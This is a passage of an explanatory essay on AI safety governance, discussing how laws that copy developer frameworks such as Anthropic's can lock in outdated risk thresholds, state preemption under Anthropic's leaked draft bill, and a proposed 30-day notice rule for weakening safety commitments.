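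Once a legislature has copied a company's practice into law, the company's later revisions offer little protection against the law becoming outdated. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than something nobody does yet, which makes such copying likely. More frequent revision can even make the problem worse, because the law falls behind current practice sooner.

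California and New York let developers set their own capability thresholds, but they define catastrophic risk in law, and later laws can copy those definitions. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's leaked draft bill by saying that its risk threshold came directly from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that such thresholds were always a compromise between worried people and industry, and that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have since changed the balance. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

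The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. If Congress had passed it unchanged, California might no longer have been able to correct the threshold for its own residents, and only another act of Congress could have changed it nationally. This is a more plausible route to lock-in than a company keeping an old framework, because the compromise would have spread from one state to the whole country without anyone testing whether it worked.

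Requiring outside consent for changes and attaching serious consequences to breaches would make a framework more binding, but would also make its mistakes harder to correct. One compromise is to slow down only the changes that weaken a commitment. For example, a developer could tighten a rule immediately but would have to publish any weakening 30 days before it took effect.

Such a rule would not have blocked any of Anthropic's revisions. But if Anthropic had first published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, the old, stricter security standard would have applied until 13 June. The company would then have had to activate its ASL-3 safeguards under that standard, wait, or announce the exclusion earlier, when outsiders could still have objected.
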